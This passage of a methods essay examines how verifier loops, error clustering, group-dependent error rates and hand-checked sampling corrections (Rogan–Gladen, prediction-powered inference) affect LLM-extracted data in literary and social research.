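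Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same passages as the first verifier. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims. The first verifier had refuted 67% of all the claims and GPT-5.4 refuted 43%, so random verdicts in the same proportions would agree 47.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is (observed − chance) / (1 − chance), which here gives 0.505, usually described as moderate agreement.

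If the loop had changed a claim only when both models refuted it, 61% of its flags would have been true hallucinations, up from 47%. It would have missed 50 of the 284 hallucinations it had caught, but avoided 122 of the 235 false alarms. The other 113 false alarms would have remained, because both models wrongly refuted the same claims, which the human audit found to be right. OpenAI makes both models, and GPT-5.4 also wrote the original answers. A verifier from another company might share fewer of these errors, but the study did not test one.

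Disagreement also helped show which accepted claims needed review. The internist found errors in three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, but in only two of 89 others.

#### Evidence from outside the model

A program that checks answers by calculating or searching is not prone to the same errors of judgment as a language model. Hall and colleagues compared their calculating verifier with three other methods on answers about company accounts. In one set, the verifier accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones. In another set, the model judge accepted only one wrong answer, so the verifier's advantage varies.

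*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a similar contrast for mathematical statements translated into a formal language. Checks with numbers found real defects that a model had missed when it compared meanings. The checking programs can also be faulty. On one dataset, all four false alarms from the numerical check occurred because it was connected wrongly to the project's data.

A program could easily have caught four of the five errors in the internist's sample. For example, one answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. In extraction, a grounding check supplies this kind of outside evidence with very little computation.

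### Loops with reliable feedback

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that correction works well with reliable outside feedback, but it found no example of prompted models successfully correcting their answers in general tasks using their own feedback. When Samanta and colleagues used the answer key to decide which answers to revise, correction produced gains of 20% to 40%, although the same models had made many correct answers wrong without that help.

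Some correction loops also improve accuracy a great deal without an answer key, which is not available in real use. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated logic problems into programs that a solver can run, and revised them about twice on average. Accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. Of the outputs that passed the final check, 8.8% were still wrong for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.4% for o4-mini.

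*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) compared good and bad feedback directly. Two models made 100 requested changes to drawings written as code, and eight people judged the results. Without feedback, a small Qwen model got 20 to 24 changes perfect, and Gemini 3 Flash got about 75.

One verifier always replied that the change had not been made, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. It improved Qwen's results to between 28 and 30 but made Gemini's worse. The two-rate model would predict this decline for a language model that was already right most of the time. Detailed feedback from Gemini raised Qwen's results to between 33 and 36, while Gemini's rose by only about two when it checked itself.

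Gemini got its best result, 85, with a verifier that gave no advice. The verifier compared each drawing with versions that people had already marked as perfect, and stopped the loop when they matched. The benefit came largely from leaving finished work alone, which keeps γ low. Reux and colleagues could build this verifier only because they already had the right answers. An extraction pipeline can come fairly close to this verifier for quotations, dates and sums by checking them against the source text. No comparable check exists for a character's emotion or importance, so a loop that revises those fields has no reliable signal for when to stop.

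## What remaining errors do to the final analysis

Even a good correction loop leaves errors in the records, and these carry over into any analysis built from the records, such as a network of characters or a count of violent scenes. The damage depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are.

### From a scene boundary to a network

In Chapter III of *Pride and Prejudice*, the Bennet women return from the ball and find Mr. Bennet, who stayed at home, still awake. Suppose the pipeline misses this change of location and records the ball and the return as one scene, with Mr. Bennet among the guests. A program that links characters who share a scene will then link him to Darcy, who appears only at the ball. It will also count one shared scene for Jane and her mother instead of two, which weakens a true link. A model that summarises the chapter from this record may write that Mr.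 Bennet went to the ball, even though every quotation in the record would pass a grounding check.

Amalvy, Labatut and Dufour (2024), in *The Role of Natural Language Processing Tasks in Automatic Literary Character Network Construction*, measured how such errors affect the final character network. They took 30 hand-annotated excerpts from novels, each about 2,000 tokens long, added random errors of one kind at a time and rebuilt the network. Wrongly joining two people did the most harm and damaged both the list of characters and the links between them. Wrongly splitting one person's mentions mainly harmed the links. Adding stray phrases as unconnected mentions had no effect, because the next step ignored them.

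Their own software, with no errors added, had an F1 of 0.70 for characters and 0.45 for links. GPT-4o, asked for the whole network in one call, scored 0.63 and 0.30. Newer models may do better on both, but links will usually remain harder because each depends on two characters. If a pipeline identifies each character correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both characters in a link right 81% of the time.

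### When errors multiply and when they cluster

If a result depends on n steps, each step is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is pⁿ. For five steps that are each right 95% of the time, that chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The same formula gives the chance that every field in a record with n fields is right.

The formula is too pessimistic when a later step repairs or ignores an earlier mistake. Errors also often cluster in difficult documents, which leaves more of the other documents perfect than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't measure how much damage each error does, and one missed chapter heading can remove dozens of records.

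The benchmark in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (Kulkarni and Kulkarni, 2026) shows strong signs that errors cluster in particular documents. It tested the extraction of 25 fields, such as revenue and the chief executive's salary, from 10,000 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The most accurate design was a correction loop in which a verifier checked the format, the consistency between fields and the evidence in the source, and a second agent corrected failures for up to three rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the loop reached a field F1 of 0.943 and got all 25 fields right in 75.8% of documents.

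If 94.3% of fields were right and the errors were independent, only 0.943²⁵, or 23%, of 25-field documents would be perfect, but about three quarters are. Differences in difficulty between fields can't explain the gap, because with independent errors they would lower the share of perfect documents. The average document has 1.4 wrong fields, but the errors are all in a quarter of the documents, which have about six each. Finding one wrong field is therefore a good reason to check the rest of that document.

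F1 only approximates accuracy here, because it doesn't count fields that the model correctly left empty. True accuracy may be higher, which would mean the errors cluster less. But independent errors could explain the entire result only if 98.9% of fields were right.

### The cost of a correction loop

Kulkarni and Kulkarni compared the loop with three other designs. The sequential design passes the document through a fixed chain of agents, and the parallel design runs several extractors at once and merges their answers. In the supervisor design, one agent assigns the work and sends back fields with low confidence scores to be retried. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also includes a cheaper version of the supervisor design, which reuses earlier answers to similar requests and gives easy fields to a cheaper model.

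| Design | Field F1 | Documents fully right | Cost per document | Cost relative to sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.903 | 64.8% | $0.187 | 1.0 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 67.2% | $0.221 | 1.2 |
| Supervisor | 0.929 | 71.8% | $0.261 | 1.4 |
| Self-correcting loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | $0.430 | 2.3 |
| Supervisor, cheaper version | 0.924 | Not reported | $0.148 | 0.8 |

Each additional perfect document costs about $1.06 when moving from the sequential to the supervisor design, and about $4.20 when moving from the supervisor to the full loop. Much of the supervisor's advantage comes from its retries, since its F1 was 0.908 without them.

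Some of the paper's summary figures don't match its tables. In the abstract, the cheaper version achieves 89% of the loop's gain in accuracy at 1.15 times the sequential cost, but in the tables it achieves about 52% of the gain at 0.79 times the cost. The models date from 2024, so the prices and error rates are out of date.

The loop also changed the kind of error that remained. Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 125 errors from each design and found that ambiguous wording in the filing caused 3% of the sequential design's errors and 39% of the loop's. The loop sometimes switched between two readings and settled on the less likely one. It reduced total errors by only about two fifths, so errors caused by ambiguous wording must have become more common. An analyst who studies ambiguous passages could therefore get worse data from the loop, even though it is more accurate overall.

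### Why a count can be wrong

A researcher who wants to know how violent a novel is may need only the number of violent scenes. Suppose a novel has 1,000 scenes, 100 of them violent, and a model labels every scene. The model's sensitivity, the share of violent scenes that it flags, is 0.8. Its specificity, the share of nonviolent scenes that it doesn't flag, is 0.95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
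|---|---|---|---|
| Violent scenes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other scenes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a novel has 1,000 scenes, 100 of them violent, and a model flags 80% of the violent scenes and 5% of the others. It flags 80 violent scenes and 45 nonviolent ones, for a total of 125, which is 25% too many. The false-positive rate is low, but it applies to nine times as many scenes. In a novel of the same length with 500 violent scenes, the same model would flag 400 of them and 25 others, for a total of 425, which is 15% too few. A larger sample of novels would not remove this bias, because the errors do not cancel out.

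If the researcher knows the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), a formula can recover the true count. Let π be the true share of violent scenes and p the share that the model flags. The flagged scenes consist of violent scenes that the model caught and other scenes that it flagged by mistake:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here the corrected share is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075/0.75 = 0.10, or 100 scenes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula the same way; statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which 45 flags are false, so it can't repair a list of violent scenes or a network built from them.

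It also assumes that both rates are accurate and apply to the scenes being counted. If specificity were really 0.93, the same 125 flags would imply only 75 violent scenes. The second assumption can easily go untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. The test set had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates applied to those pairs.

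*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when Se + Sp is close to 1, because it then divides by a number near zero. The formula also doesn't help when a weak verifier flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect flagged no defects in one set of conversations. The researchers concluded that a rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

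### Errors that differ between groups

Most literary studies compare groups, such as genres or periods. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. With the rates above, a true difference of 40 percentage points would appear as 30, which is too small but in the right direction.

If a model's error rates differ between groups, its counts can show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist. Suppose a war novel and a detective novel each have 100 violent scenes out of 1,000. Characters in the detective novel often discuss an old murder over tea, and the model mistakes some of these conversations for violence, so its specificity is 0.90 there and 0.95 in the war novel. It flags 170 scenes in the detective novel and 125 in the war novel. Correcting both counts with the average specificity,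 0.925, widens the gap, giving 131 for the detective novel and 69 for the war novel. To correct the counts properly, the researcher needs separate error rates for each group.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found this problem by comparing Claude Haiku 5.5's toxicity labels with crowd workers' labels for 1.25 million comments on news sites. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. Replies deeper in a discussion address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points.

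High agreement with human labels does not rule out bias in the final analysis, because the agreement score doesn't reflect where the errors occur. Yue and Vance calculated that labels from a model with near-perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.9) could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65 points.

Errors that are rare and follow no pattern can be harmless. *Dementia-R1* (2026) describes an audit of values that a model extracted from 600 clinical notes. The audit found 11 errors with no consistent direction, and the researchers' predictions about patients hardly changed even when they added far more errors than that.

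### Split characters in French serial novels

Barré, Bourgois and Poibeau had to deal with an error that could have produced the main finding of their November 2026 study of French fiction, *Serialization and the Character-System*. They asked how evenly novels divide attention among their characters. Critics disagree about whether nineteenth-century novels serialized in newspapers are stories of a dominant hero, such as the Count of Monte Cristo, or sprawling plots with many central characters.

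The researchers processed 12,011 novels from 1800 to 1940 with specialised coreference software. For each novel, they kept the 20 most mentioned characters, linked those who appeared in the same sentence, and scored how central each one was. They calculated the Gini coefficient of these scores, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all characters are equally central and approaches 1 when one dominates.

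Average concentration was lowest in the 1850s and 1860s and then rose, from 0.407 in 1855–1875 to 0.451 in 1920–1940. Novels by 35 authors who wrote mainly for newspapers averaged 0.393, compared with 0.433 for novels by 65 other literary authors. Adjusting for period, genre and literary status reduced the difference to 0.030 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.053). This supports the view that serial novels spread attention more widely, although Barré and colleagues classified authors, not individual novels, as serial.

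Coreference errors could falsely produce this result. If the software splits a hero into three people, the hero's centrality is divided among them and the novel appears less concentrated. The software split the villain of Gaston Leroux's serial *Le Mystère de la chambre jaune* in this way because he goes by several names.

Barré and colleagues therefore checked 12 novels by hand. Identity precision averaged 95.15% and identity recall 83.59%, so the software split characters more often than it merged them. For three of the novels, which had complete annotations, they could also compare the final measure:

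| Novel | Characters, by hand | Characters, by software | Gini, by hand | Gini, by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manon Lescaut* | 61 | 106 | 0.564 | 0.545 |
| *Indiana* | 81 | 77 | 0.617 | 0.537 |
| *Dans les ruines* | 59 | 190 | 0.462 | 0.448 |

The software's character count was most accurate for *Indiana*, but its Gini coefficient was least accurate there because it had split the heroine into more than one character. In *Dans les ruines* it found three times too many characters, but this had little effect on the result because most of the extra ones were minor. Someone judging the pipeline by its character counts would wrongly conclude that it did better on *Indiana* than on *Dans les ruines*.

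All three Gini coefficients were too low. A bias of the same size in every novel would not affect the comparison, but it could be skewed if the software split characters more often in serial novels. The software apparently did not, since identity recall averaged 85.5% in the three serial novels and 82.9% in the other nine.

This is reassuring but weak evidence. The serial average depends heavily on *Les Trois Mousquetaires*, at 97.4%. The other two serial novels average 79.6%, below the non-serial figure. Barré and colleagues acknowledge that 12 novels are too few to rule out a difference, and that serial heroes often use disguises and false names, which coreference software tends to split into separate characters.

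Other large studies have tested extraction accuracy on only one of the groups they compared. *A City of Millions* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to extract 70,509 social networks from Project Gutenberg texts and found that networks in non-fiction were larger and less clustered than those in fiction. It tested accuracy only on fiction. The model's output limit also cut off some of the largest networks, which probably made the difference in size look smaller than it is.

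### Adjusting results with a hand-checked sample

A random sample checked by hand can both measure the remaining errors and correct the result. People should label the sample without seeing the model's answers. In prediction-powered inference, the analyst takes the model's average over all items and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) writes this as

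estimate = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a researcher reads a random 200 of the 1,000 scenes and finds 20 violent ones, while the model flagged 25 of the same 200. The model's rate in the sample is 2.5 percentage points too high, so the researcher lowers its overall rate from 12.5% to 10%, or 100 scenes. If the model missed four violent scenes in the sample and flagged nine others by mistake, the 95% confidence interval is about 69 to 131 scenes. The interval from the 200 human labels alone would be about 63 to 137.

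The gain is modest because this model makes many errors. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that with a poor enough model, the method can do worse than using the human labels alone. A variant called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

Replacing the model's labels with human ones only in the sample leaves the other 800 labels biased, and the total would be 20 + 100 = 120. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns against this shortcut and describes a better method, design-based supervised learning. With this method, the analyst can sample some items more heavily than others, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The method then weights each correction by the inverse of that chance.

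This makes it practical to sample flagged and accepted items separately:

| Group | Scenes | Checked | Each stands for | Errors found | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as violent | 125 | 50 | 2.5 scenes | 18 false flags | −45 |
| Not flagged | 875 | 175 | 5 scenes | 4 missed scenes | +20 |

The corrected count is 125 − 45 + 20 = 100, with an interval of about 78 to 122. Checking only the flagged scenes would have given 80. The same design works for records that a verifier has accepted or rejected. Masimov and colleagues used a version of it to review accepted claims.

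A small sample of accepted records can make the accepted records as a whole look more accurate than they are. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), researchers checked all 63 records that at least one of two automatic graders had flagged, and 49 random records that both had accepted. All 49 were right, but up to 6% of the accepted records could plausibly still be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes a different limit in its own sample of ten facts. The sample measured the extractor's precision but could not show whether the pipeline's audit catches bad facts, because the audit had accepted all ten.

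To estimate omissions, an analyst has to sample the text instead of the records. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) did this for crashes in which Texas police recorded that someone involved was pregnant. A word search selected 6,840 of 5,018,079 police narratives, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The same model then screened a random tenth of the narratives the search had not selected for missed cases.

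Human coders read 407 narratives without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample included extra cases the model was unsure about, so Rafe and Das weighted the results to match the full set. Among the narratives the word search had found, the model's sensitivity was 0.999 and its specificity 1.000. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. Most of the 134 added cases came from narratives the word search had missed, so checking only the model's output would have left out nearly all of them.

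Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen formula only to the narratives found by the search. Across all five million narratives, a specificity of 99.9% would produce about 5,000 false positives, nearly as many as the true cases, and even a tiny error in the specificity would make the corrected count unreliable. Their correction also doesn't account for pregnancies that officers left out of the narratives. They estimate that officers recorded about 3% of the pregnant drivers expected in crashes.

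Free software such as the Python package ppi_py, listed in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), can do the calculations for averages and regressions. Its results depend on the quality of the human labels, and a random sample can miss the few items that most affect the estimate. In Yue and Vance's simulations, some trends depended heavily on comments in small discussions, and intervals from PPI++ that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so as little as 55% of the time.

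Networks need larger sampling units, because checking one mention at a time doesn't show whether a link is right. For the French study, the natural unit would be a whole hand-annotated novel, sampled from both serial and non-serial authors. If the errors vary as much as they did in the three annotated novels, measuring the difference in bias to within 0.015, half the reported effect, would take roughly 45 novels in each group.
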